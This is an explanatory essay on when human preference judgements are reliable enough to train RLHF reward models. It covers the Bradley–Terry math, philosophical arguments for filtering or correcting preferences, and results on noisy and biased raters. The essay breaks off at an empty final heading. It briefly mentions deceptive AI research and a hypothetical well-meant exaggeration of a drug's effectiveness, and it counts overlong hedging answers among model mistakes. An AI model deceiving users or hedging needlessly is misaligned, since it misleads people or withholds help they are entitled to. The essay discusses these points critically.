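# When human preference judgements are reliable enough to train AI reward models

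## How human judgements train a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. A person, called the rater, picks the best of two or more answers to the same request. A separate reward model learns from many such preference judgements to score any answer, and the developer then trains the assistant to write answers that score well. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and it later became a standard part of building chat assistants.

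Developers rely on human judgements because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. People also find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, Lambert gives this as a core reason the data works so well. But raters misread things, lack facts and contradict themselves. Developers therefore have to decide which judgements to keep, drop or correct, and they need a way to check a rater that doesn't rely only on another rater's opinion.

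### Comparing answers

Suppose a user asks an assistant how much of a common painkiller an adult can safely take in a day, and a rater has to choose between two answers. Answer A confidently gives one figure in a single sentence, but the figure is too high. Answer B gives the correct maximum, adds that people with liver disease should take less, and suggests asking a pharmacist.

Early RLHF used much simpler comparisons. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. Judging which of two robots was walking better required no outside knowledge. The contractor could choose a clip, call the two equal, or declare them impossible to compare, in which case the researchers left the pair out. An average comparison took three to five seconds.

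Text is harder to rate. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors, chosen partly by a screening test, helped turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT. The contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. Raters then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking K answers gives K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four answers give six and nine give 36. Most of the prompts came from customers, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater may interpret a prompt differently from what the customer meant.

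Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points. Developers commonly keep only which answer was chosen and which was rejected, and discard the strength of the preference. Lambert points out that the chosen answer does not have to be correct, only better than the alternatives shown. If both answers to the dose question were wrong, the reward model would still learn from the rater's comparison.

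### From comparisons to scores

The usual reward model rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score, r, and the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a rater prefers one to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one. The predicted chance that the person will prefer the higher-scoring response is about 73% with a gap of 1, about 88% with a gap of 2, and more than 99% with a gap of 5. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it, and a score of 3 means nothing without another score to compare it to.

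The reward model itself is usually a language model with a final layer that puts out a single number. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on RLHF, derives its training rule from the formula. Training should make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimising this quantity, the loss, averaged over the comparisons:

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \quad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

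Suppose the model scores B one point above A. If the next rater picks B, the loss is 0.31 and the scores shift a little further apart. If she picks A, the loss is 1.31 and the scores are pushed closer together, nearly three times as strongly. A judgement that contradicts the current scores moves them more than one that agrees with them, whether the rater has noticed something the scores don't reflect or has clicked the wrong button.

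When many raters judge the same pair of answers, the fitted gap between the answers' rewards settles at the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. If 70 raters in 100 pick the wrong answer, A, the gap is ln(70/30), or about 0.85 in A's favour. Asking 10,000 raters would estimate the gap more precisely, but if they lean the same way, it would still favour A by about as much.

The formula assumes that a rater ranks all possible answers on a single, stable scale and departs from that ranking only by chance. Chance affects her choice a good deal when two answers are close, and hardly at all when they are far apart. Christiano and colleagues thought that people also make mistakes on easy questions, such as pressing the wrong button. They therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which means she picks the worse clip at least 5% of the time, however bad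 it is.

That adjustment doesn't help with a rater whose preferences are circular. Suppose she prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, all equally strongly. No three scores can reproduce these preferences, and the best fit gives all three answers the same score, as it would if she had no preference among them.

Lambert describes the formula as "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) argues that people's preferences drift, possibly even while they label one example after another. The way a screen displays the options also influences the choice. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that a single number can represent a person's preferences if those preferences are complete, never run in circles and meet two further conditions. In *Lecture 8* of the same course,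 Lambert says more bluntly that essentially none of these conditions are true of RLHF. He relies on economics and psychology rather than on counts of how often working raters' preferences drift or run in circles. A formula can be useful even if its assumptions are false, but those counts matter for judging how much harm the assumptions do.

Ouyang and colleagues split InstructGPT's raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters in the training groups and 69.6% of the choices of raters in the held-out group. The models therefore generalised fairly well to new raters, at least within one pool of contractors. Their errors are harder to interpret, because careless raters, differences of taste and a weak reward model would all produce them.

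### Training the assistant on the scores

In the last stage the assistant writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No rater takes part. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts here without any human labels. The quantity they maximised, leaving out an optional term that preserves older skills, was the average of

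$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the probability that the assistant now gives this answer and π₀ the probability before this stage began. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and β sets its size. Without some such brake, training can push the assistant towards odd text that scores highly though no rater would like it.

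The penalty does not protect against raters who are wrong. For a given prompt, the expression reaches its maximum when the odds of A against B equal the original odds multiplied by exp((r_A − r_B)/β). With the gap of 0.85 from the dose question and an illustrative β of 0.2, this factor is about 69. An assistant that started out equally likely to give either answer would now give the dangerous one about 99% of the time when it gave one of the two. Real training only approaches this optimum, but it can still lead the assistant to almost always give an answer that 70% of raters preferred.

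The method improved InstructGPT's factual accuracy as well as its popularity with raters. Raters preferred the largest version's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should draw only on supplied text, InstructGPT models' answers contained invented information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These gains reflect the written demonstrations as well as the comparisons, so they can't be attributed to preference judgements alone. Ouyang and colleagues also limit their claim to alignment with the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers.

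### Ways for a judgement to fail

The rater who picks A, the wrong dose, may know the correct maximum and care most about accuracy, but have mixed up the two columns or been swayed by A's confident tone. In that case her choice is an error, meaning a judgement that departs from the rater's own standard because of a slip, a misreading or a bias.

Or she may not know the maximum. Both figures look plausible to her, and she prefers the answer that gets to the point. This is ignorance, because she lacks a fact that would change her judgement. She has applied her standard correctly to what she knows, and would switch to B if someone showed her the package leaflet.

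A rater is inconsistent when her own judgements conflict. Comparing the same two answers, she might prefer A on Monday and B on Thursday, or pick A as both the more helpful and the less helpful. With a third answer, she might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Inconsistency shows that there is a problem but not which judgement to trust.

Whether a rater has made an error depends on the standard, which may not be her own, since raters can play different roles. Where criteria conflicted, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness to the user when collecting training data, but asked raters to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. They also counted "long hedging answers to simple questions" among InstructGPT's mistakes. A rater who marks B down for its caveats may be following her instructions as she understands them.

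Developers can filter a suspect judgement by dropping it or giving it less weight, or do the same to everything the rater has produced. Some filtering is routine. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data, worth around $500,000 and delivered over six weeks, in which the buyer expects to throw out a larger share of the early batches. Developers can also correct a suspect judgement by replacing it with an estimate of what the rater would have said had she been careful, informed and consistent. Both methods need a test that the judgement fails, but correcting also requires a claim about the rater's idealised preference, which is a choice she never made. A bad test can do damage with either method. For example, dropping everyone who disagrees with the majority on the dose question would remove the 30 raters who got it right.

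In measurement theory, a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Judgements can be reliable without being valid. Suppose a rater is judging which of two pieces of medical advice is safer, but always prefers the more confident one. Answer A is more confident and answer B is safer. She picks A all 100 times she sees the pair, even when the question is reworded, the columns are swapped or a month has passed. Her choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly, but they are all wrong. A second rater who picks B 60 times out of 100 would do worse on any test of consistency, yet a reward model would learn the right order from her choices and the wrong order from the first rater's.

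Agreement within a group of raters doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *JudgmentBench* that raters can agree closely because they all respond to surface cues that are only loosely connected to quality. Testing for consistency can expose some bad judgements, but checking an answer about a drug dose, for example, eventually requires someone to look up the correct dose.

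### Human preference judgements in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward for training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two others alongside RLHF. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for example against a known solution to a mathematics problem. With rubrics, a language model grades the answer against a list of written criteria. Developers also use AI feedback, in which a model makes the comparisons instead of a human rater. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), verifiable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a program can check, while preference-based reward models apply almost anywhere but need preference data and can be opaque.

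DeepSeek, a large Chinese AI developer, reports that it has sharply reduced its use of human judgements. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of its models, describes rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the company stopped using a conventional reward model, which learns to give each answer a single score. Instead, the model under training judges answers using rubrics. By the company's own account, this improves performance with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". If this is right, training still depends on human judgement, and a mistaken annotation may matter more because there are fewer others to average it out.

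Preference data can also be used to train models that write and apply rubrics. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write criteria and another to apply them, and rewards both when their verdict matches the preference recorded in a dataset of compared answers. A mistaken preference would teach the models a mistaken criterion. The recorded preferences could come from people or from an AI system.

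There is some evidence that experts judge answers better by comparing them than by scoring them against a rubric. Yang and colleagues had practising lawyers use both methods on 30 legal tasks, with answers that Claude Opus 4.6 had been prompted to write at three levels of quality. The ranking from the comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, against 0.15 for the rubric scores (1 would be perfect agreement), and comparing took less than half the time. The advantage was smaller for individual judgements, at 67% against 54%. The result depends on the rubrics used and on whether the prompts really produced better and worse legal work. Still, it gives developers a reason not to assume that written criteria can replace a lawyer's overall impression.

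Developers of the leading assistants do not disclose how much human preference data they use. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning", a phrase that covers both human and AI-generated preferences. Lambert writes that the exact balance between the two in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it.

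A developer would probably use several of these sources to judge answers to the dose question. A program could compare each figure with a reference table, and a rubric could include a criterion for mentioning liver disease. It is harder to write a rule in advance for whether B's caution helps the user or just clutters a simple answer, so the developer still needs a person's judgement for that, or a model that imitates one.

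## Philosophical arguments for filtering and correcting preferences

Moral philosophers and economists had to decide which human judgements to trust long before anyone trained a reward model. Philosophers test moral theories against people's judgements of particular cases, and many economists define a person's welfare by what she prefers. Both know that people judge badly when they are tired, misinformed or have something to gain. Some filter out the bad judgements, and others try to correct them.

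### Competent judges and ideal observers

The American political philosopher John Rawls described a filter for moral judgements in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He wanted principles that would explain people's sound moral judgements, so he needed a way to recognise sound judgements without already assuming those principles. He used the filter to test first the person judging and then the judgement itself.

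Rawls defines a competent judge without reference to the conclusions she reaches. She has at least average intelligence, knows what an average intelligent person could be expected to know about the world, and knows the facts of the case. She looks for reasons on both sides, changes her mind when the evidence calls for it, and allows for her own prejudices. She also understands the conflicting interests sympathetically.

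Even a competent judge sometimes judges badly, so Rawls kept only her considered judgements. She must not risk punishment for her answer or stand to gain from it. The case must involve a real conflict, and she must have looked into the facts and heard each side. She must feel certain of her verdict, and other competent judges must tend to agree with it in similar cases. She must also reach the verdict without consciously applying a moral principle, because otherwise it couldn't serve as independent evidence for that principle.

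Rawls uses all of these conditions to filter judgements. He sets aside any that fail and doesn't estimate what the judge would otherwise have said. Few paid ratings would meet them. A rater comparing two answers about a painkiller has no patient in front of her, may not have time to look anything up, and could lose the work if she disagrees with the developer too often. The condition about agreement helps only if the test of competence has already excluded ill-informed judges.

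In section 9 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls discards judgements that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. He then adds a second stage, in which a person compares her remaining judgements with general principles and revises whichever she finds less convincing, until the two fit together. He calls the result reflective equilibrium. In this stage the person corrects her own judgements, after seeing what they imply.

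Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) argues that to call an act wrong is to say that an ideal observer would disapprove of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine every situation, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise a normal human being. No rater meets these conditions, so using them to filter judgements would leave none, and they only make sense as a guide to correcting judgements.

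Firth's observer would give the same verdict whoever asked. Giubilini and Savulescu, in *The artificial moral advisor*, propose an AI adviser that is just as disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but that takes into account the principles and values of the person it advises. Under Firth's standard, two raters who still disagree after their judgements have been corrected cannot both be right. Raters corrected by the adviser might still disagree because they value different things, and a developer would have no reason to remove that disagreement from the training data.

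### True and informed preferences

The economist John Harsanyi made a similar distinction for preferences in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). A person's manifest preferences are the ones her behaviour displays, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most favourable to rational choice. Harsanyi held that a society should try to satisfy true preferences, so his conditions correct people's manifest preferences.

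Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy or malice, even when they are true preferences. He needed a separate argument for this, because a person can be calm, careful and well informed and still be spiteful.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, brought the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He lists several things an AI system might follow, including a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, and her informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she were rational and informed. Nobody can observe informed preferences directly, so a developer would have to correct the observed ones, and to do that she would have to decide which changes count as improvements.

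According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), Gabriel argues instead that a system should do what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that it is far from clear how to put such abstract principles, or the idea of an ideal observer, into practice.

### A method for correcting moral judgements

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a practical way to correct judgements. It starts with a kidney surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would receive a dead donor's kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the patients' charts and presumably liked some of them more than others.

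Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg trace mistaken judgements to a few sources. People are ignorant of relevant facts, or forget or overlook them. They get confused when many considerations point in different directions. Anger, disgust or fear can fix their attention on a small part of the case. People are also biased, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count cognitive biases and favouritism towards friends and family as bias, as well as racial and gender prejudice.

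Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg then argue that people accept these as errors by their own standards. People criticise each other's moral judgements for being ignorant or biased, even if they don't apply the same test to themselves. On this view, correcting for ignorance or bias recovers people's "deeply-held values rather than their fleeting foibles", without imposing an outside standard on them.

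The argument for correcting preferences is most convincing when the problem is ignorance, such as not knowing the maximum dose. Bias and emotion are harder cases, because people can agree that bias is bad and still disagree about what is biased. Someone may rank a patient lower because he drank heavily, and think this is fair. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that opponents often accuse each other of such errors, and propose to settle the matter by predicting what each side would say without those errors. But to make that prediction, one must first decide whether the attitude to drinking is an error or a value.

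Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg model the prediction on an argument by the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall. He argued in the 1970s that most Americans knew too little about the death penalty to judge it, and that better-informed citizens would find it shocking and unjust. They generalize this "Marshall hypothesis" to claim that researchers can use statistics to estimate what the public would believe under better conditions. They consider the hypothesis confirmed and cite one study from 1976, which is weak support for such a broad method.

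The proposed method has a descriptive part and a corrective part. In the descriptive part, researchers ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of a patient should and should not influence who gets a kidney. The researchers tidy the answers, add features that ethicists have suggested, and check the list with new participants. In early surveys, most people thought that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should count, and that race, gender, religion and wealth should not. Participants were more divided about criminal records and the number of a patient's dependants.

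Participants then choose between pairs of patients for whom the accepted features conflict. For example, one patient might have waited longer, while the other would live longer after the transplant. Participants may also flip a coin, which helps to show which differences they consider significant. A machine learning system uses these choices to build a model of each person's judgements. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg use choices because people seem better at naming relevant features than at saying how much weight each should have. They also expect the features to interact. Having several children might count in a patient's favour, but not if the patient has been convicted of abusing them.

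The corrective part then changes the model's predictions to match what an informed, rational and impartial person would say:

- **Ignorance.** Researchers quiz participants on what they know, or give different participants no, some, moderate or much information, and measure how the judgements change. If a person's judgement changes and she considers the new fact relevant, the informed judgement is closer to her real values.
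- **Confusion.** Researchers vary how many features each patient has, for instance three, six or nine. A feature that matters to a participant only when there are nine may be a product of confusion, and the system can predict what she would have chosen in a simpler case.
- **Bias.** Researchers hide features such as race. Since a postcode can still reveal race, they also compare the chances of black and white patients who are otherwise alike and adjust the model for any gap. To do this, they need the very data that they hid from participants.
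- **Inconsistency.** People judge the same case differently on different days and in different wordings, as researchers have since checked with repeated kidney questions. If order or wording affects the judgement, the system predicts what a person who had seen both versions would say.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had not tested all of these corrections and point out weaknesses in some. For example, it can be hard to tell confusion from a reasonable response to context. A participant who weighs age only when she sees a patient's full history may be overwhelmed, or she may have learned something that makes age matter.

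Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also respond to people who doubt that morality has correct answers. They say the system doesn't need such answers, because it predicts what people would judge. They offer these predictions as evidence of what is right. This reply doesn't answer critics who argue that nobody can calibrate moral judgement without independent answers to check it against. Other critics fear that people will lose the skill of judging for themselves and fail to notice the system's mistakes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think these dangers are exaggerated and outweighed by the benefits.

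Much of their defence depends on the surgeon keeping the final decision. If the system agrees with him, he can be more confident. If it disagrees, he has a reason to think again or ask a colleague. But when a developer training a reward model replaces a rater's choice of A with a predicted choice of B, the prediction goes straight into training and the rater has no chance to reject it. To give her the same protection as the surgeon, the developer would have to send the corrected judgement back to her.

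Patients who join early trials of cancer drugs often overestimate their chance of benefiting. Some would probably decline if they knew the real odds, while others might join however poor the odds were. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, who give this example, treat the number who would change their minds as an open empirical question.

### Whether there is a single corrected answer

Correcting a preference requires a right answer to correct it towards. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that full information always provides one. A person may need to know what it is like to live a life before she can judge how good it would be for her, and she can't have all of that knowledge at once. Someone familiar with every way of life can't also know what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community without knowing the alternatives. If she tried the lives one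 after another, the earlier ones would change how she experienced the later ones.

Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), adds that a person who could take in all this information would have to be very different from the original person. It isn't obvious why the changed person's wishes should decide what is good for the original.

Both objections concern whole lives, but most corrections to training data can be far smaller. The rater who doesn't know the maximum dose needs one fact, and learning it won't make her a different person. A developer can show her the leaflet and ask again. The objections have more force when an assistant advises someone on whether to leave a marriage or a religion. A rater might reach different conclusions depending on the order in which she read the same material, and calling one of them her true preference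 would be arbitrary. In such cases, the developer could keep the original judgement and mark it as uncertain.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden make a different criticism in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). Some economists try to "purify" preferences by removing the effects of psychological error. The paper argues that they treat a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and assume that removing the shell would reveal consistent preferences. It finds no good psychological evidence that such an agent exists. Suppose a customer takes cake when the cafeteria displays cake first, and fruit when it displays fruit first. She may have made no mistake of fact or logic either time, because what she feels like eating may simply depend on what she sees first.

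Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg are open to this criticism because they compare a person's corrected judgements to her competence in a language, meaning the knowledge of grammar she has even when she makes slips of the tongue. The critics doubt that her preferences have any such orderly basis. If the critics are right, averaging a rater's answers to two wordings of a question produces a number but doesn't uncover what she really thinks.

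Some errors, however, can be identified without assuming an inner agent. If a rater meant to pick B and clicked on A, she can say so. If she believed a false figure, the evidence against it is in the leaflet. The criticism applies mainly to inconsistency, where two choices conflict and there is no better reason to treat one as the rater's real preference than the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a way to decide at least some of these cases. They treat many biases as the result of using limited time and attention sensibly, and give more weight to choices that people made after longer thought. This assumption is reasonable, but behaviour alone can't confirm it, because the same behaviour can fit many combinations of preferences and mistakes.

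### The reasons behind a preference

A preference judgement records that a rater chose A over B, but not why. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so preferences are not basic facts about people. They propose modelling a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options separately by each value she cares about, weighs these evaluations against each other where she can, and then decides.

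In the dose question, a rater might judge the two answers on accuracy, brevity and caution, then choose A. If she wrongly believes A's figure is correct, she has misjudged its accuracy, and learning the right figure would correct that. If she knows B is more accurate but cares more about brevity, she has weighed the values in an unusual way, which may not be a mistake. If she meant to choose B but clicked on A, her only error was in recording her choice. All three cases produce the same data, so a developer who sees only the choice can't tell which raters need correcting.

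A person may also weigh two options without reaching a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe cases in which she neither prefers one option nor finds the two equally good, because they are good in ways she can't compare. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at serious risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. A rater who must choose between two such answers may choose differently next time, and more information wouldn't necessarily help her decide.

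Asking about a preference can also help create it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on decades of research to conclude that asking for a preference is itself an intervention. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two carry the same information. After making a choice, people often value the option they took more highly, especially when their original preference was weak. Correcting a preference raises the same problem, because if a researcher quizzes a rater, informs her and then asks again, the new answer may partly be a product of the interview.

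Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution when people change their minds because they have learned something. But people's preferences also drift, and people choose new ways of life or adapt their wishes to oppressive or addictive surroundings. In these cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so we can't choose between them by favouring informed preferences.

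Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' own account of RLHF offers a good reply in defence of correction. They point out that raters rarely say what they want for themselves. Developers ask them whether an answer follows the instructions, or whether it is truthful or harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these goodness-of-a-kind judgements, because the rater judges whether something is a good example of its kind. A person who hates spicy food can still recognise a good curry recipe. For such a judgement, the developer only needs to know whether the rater applied the criterion properly, and doesn't have to reconstruct the rater's deepest values. This works well when raters are asked which answer gives the right dose, but less well when they are asked simply which answer is better, because they then have to weigh the criteria themselves.

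### Coherent preferences for bad things

Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that a developer who overcame all these difficulties and obtained preferences free of slips and contradictions still shouldn't train AI on them. In their view, even coherent preferences that a community considers legitimate often damage societies. They want developers to train AI systems to be competent, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to adapt to different values only above this "floor".

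They chose these four because each depends on something outside human preference. Accuracy depends on reality, and competence on results, such as whether a patient recovers. Honesty depends on whether a system's statements match its own estimates of what is true, and lawfulness on whether rules apply predictably to everyone. Kazeev and Phan think raters often fail to reward these qualities. People say they want accurate answers, but in the moment they choose the ones that feel right given what they already believe. Raters who lack expertise judge by fluency, confidence and length.

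Kazeev and Phan consider it a real improvement to ask people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. But they object that the question still treats accuracy as mattering only if people prefer it. They make the same objection to a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. Even idealised people might approve of some well-meant deception, such as an exaggerated account of how well a drug works that could persuade patients to keep taking it. Kazeev and Phan would forbid the exaggeration whatever idealised people wanted.

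They support their broader claim with surveys of public attitudes. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of respondents said that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable. But Kazeev and Phan describe such attitudes as a rational response to corrupt institutions, and say that the same people want a fair society. A defender of idealised preferences could still reply that people who tolerate bribes because they have no alternative might reject them if they had one. Harsanyi would call the preference for rejecting bribes their true one. Other examples, such as widespread mistakes about how many of the world's children have been vaccinated, show ignorance, which correction is meant to address.

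The floor also leaves much to preference. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that someone has to choose which results count, since a recommendation about schooling could aim at higher earnings, independence or civic unity. They treat disagreement about the goal as a legitimate difference in values. They also admit that their defence of the floor comes from within a particular tradition. In the dose question, their proposal would not let the rater decide the maximum dose, and few defenders of informed preferences would object. It offers little help in deciding whether B's extra caution is worth the extra words.

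The disagreement is about honesty in cases like the exaggerated drug claim. Anyone who treats the judgement of informed, careful people as final must allow the exaggeration if those people would approve of it. Kazeev and Phan's view requires a rule against it that doesn't depend on approval, and better preference data can't provide that rule.

### What raters are there to do

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Steve Coyne, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, distinguishes three roles that can give a rater's judgement weight. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, which means that their decision gives the developer a reason to act because of who they are, whether or not they are right.

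Coyne finds all three in practice. He reads InstructGPT as a case of extension, partly because Ouyang and colleagues chose raters who tended to agree with the researchers, with a soft cut-off of 75%. In a 2022 paper on training an AI assistant, Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't filter raters by agreement, which treats them more as sources of evidence. His example of authority is "jury learning", a 2022 method in which a system's user chooses which groups of people decide its verdicts, and in what proportions.

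Coyne doesn't go through slips, missing facts and inconsistency one by one, but the roles imply roughly the following treatment:

| What the rater does | A slip | A missing fact | Inconsistency | Disagreement with other raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extends the designers' judgement | Replace with the designers' answer | Brief or replace the rater | Treat as noise | Treat as noise |
| Gives evidence about a fact | Drop or correct | Choose someone who knows | Trust the rater less | At least one rater is wrong |
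| Gives evidence about a community's views | Ask again | Keep, if the community lacks it too | The view may be unsettled | Keep, as part of the result |
| Has authority | Ask again | Inform the rater and keep her vote | Ask the rater to decide | Settle by a fair rule |

Under extension, the rater's idealised preference is irrelevant. Even a perfectly informed, calm and consistent rater fails if she wouldn't give the answer the designers would give, and they can overrule her without any theory of her true values. Rawls's conditions fit best where raters give evidence about facts. Coyne uses medication dosage as an example of a question with an objective answer, for which developers should prefer raters with relevant expertise, so dropping a rater who knows nothing about medicines is easy to justify.

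Filtering and correction have different effects when judgements are used as evidence about a community. If a developer wants to know what the public finds offensive, and a third of the public doesn't know a word's history, the sample should include raters who don't know it. Removing them would make the estimate worse. Correcting their answers would estimate what an informed public would think, as Marshall tried to do. That may be worth knowing, but presenting it as public opinion would be misleading.

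Excluding ignorant raters is hardest to justify when raters have the authority to decide. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature". Their claim to decide rests on being a random or representative sample of the population, and a sample that excludes everyone who fails a knowledge test no longer represents the people who would fail it. The developer also writes the test, which gives her control over a decision she had promised to leave to others. Badly informed citizens can still vote, and the same reasoning supports keeping badly informed raters. This reasoning doesn't apply to accidental clicks, because they don't express the rater's decision. Coyne also requires a rater's answer to be a reasonable view of the question, so a judgement about harmfulness has to be about harm.

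Few of today's raters could claim this protection. Coyne thinks that being hired does not by itself give a single rater authority. The group of raters must be representative, and the developer must have agreed to be bound by it, which developers rarely do explicitly. He is more concerned about developers who claim public backing for their systems while removing raters who disagree with them, because these developers seem to share responsibility for the results while keeping control.

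Coyne advises splitting a judgement into parts and giving each part to raters in a suitable role. The figures in the two dose answers are a matter of evidence, so a developer can drop a rater who doesn't know the maximum dose. He would mostly leave questions of style, such as whether B is too wordy, to the designers. He thinks raters with authority should decide whether an assistant should discuss a disputed election at all. The developer could still give those raters the facts before they decide, as a court does with a jury, but whoever chooses the facts can influence the decision.

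## Mathematical results on learning from mistaken judges

To correct a rater's judgement, a developer has to infer from her choice what she would have chosen without the mistake. Whether this is possible depends on whether the rater's mistakes are biased in one direction, and on what the developer knows about them besides the choices themselves.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose a rater truly prefers one answer to another with probability P, and a slip then reverses her recorded choice with probability e. The first answer wins if she preferred it and didn't slip, or if she preferred the other and did:

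$$P_{\text{observed}} = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = e + (1-2e)P$$

If the slip rate e is below one half, the observed rate is above 50% exactly when P is, so slips shrink the margin but don't change the ranking. A score gap of 1 gives a P of 73%, and an e of 0.2 lowers the observed rate to about 64%. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random answers 10% of the time, which corresponds to an e of 0.05.

When judges mistakenly reverse their choice at a rate e, the preferred response's lead over 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2e. The number of comparisons needed to detect that lead grows with the inverse square of its size, so a mistake rate of 0.2 multiplies the data needed by about 2.8, and a rate of 0.4 multiplies it by 25.

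Slips also shrink the estimated gaps between scores if the developer ignores them. With e at 0.2, a true gap of 1 is estimated as 0.57 and a true gap of 5 as only 1.36, so a terrible answer looks little worse than a mediocre one. A developer who knows e can recover the true gap from the equation for P. She can sometimes estimate e from how often raters agree, if their slips are independent.

Bias, by contrast, can reverse the ranking. In the dose question, suppose that by the rater's own standard the wrong answer, A, deserves 1 point less than B, but she unknowingly adds 1.5 points for its confident tone. A then seems half a point better than B and wins about 62% of the time, instead of the 27% it should. Collecting more data makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

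The bias doesn't cause a poor fit either, because quality plus a bonus for a confident tone is still a single score. Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2023 that unlimited comparisons by a rater who follows the formula determine all the scores, up to an added constant. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that each choice probability fixes the gap between two scores. Here the gap is 0.5, which could be −1 for quality plus 1.5 for tone, or 0.5 for quality and nothing for tone.

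Developers can't assume that their raters' mistakes are random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, report that inconsistency in two datasets was "systematic and directionally biased". *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that if a bias affects only some kinds of prompt, a limited number of comparisons may be too few to distinguish a biased source of feedback from an unbiased one. Halving the bias roughly quadruples the number of affected comparisons needed to detect it, because the information in each one shrinks with the square of the bias. Additional structure in the problem can remove this difficulty.

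Even perfect raters' choices would show only which answer is better, not by how much. The Bradley–Terry formula estimates the strength of a preference from how often raters choose each answer, but a rater who never errs always picks the better one, whether it is slightly or vastly better. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) proves that training on comparisons alone can produce a significantly suboptimal model, even if the comparisons are unlimited and free of noise.

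### Modelling the rater's mistakes

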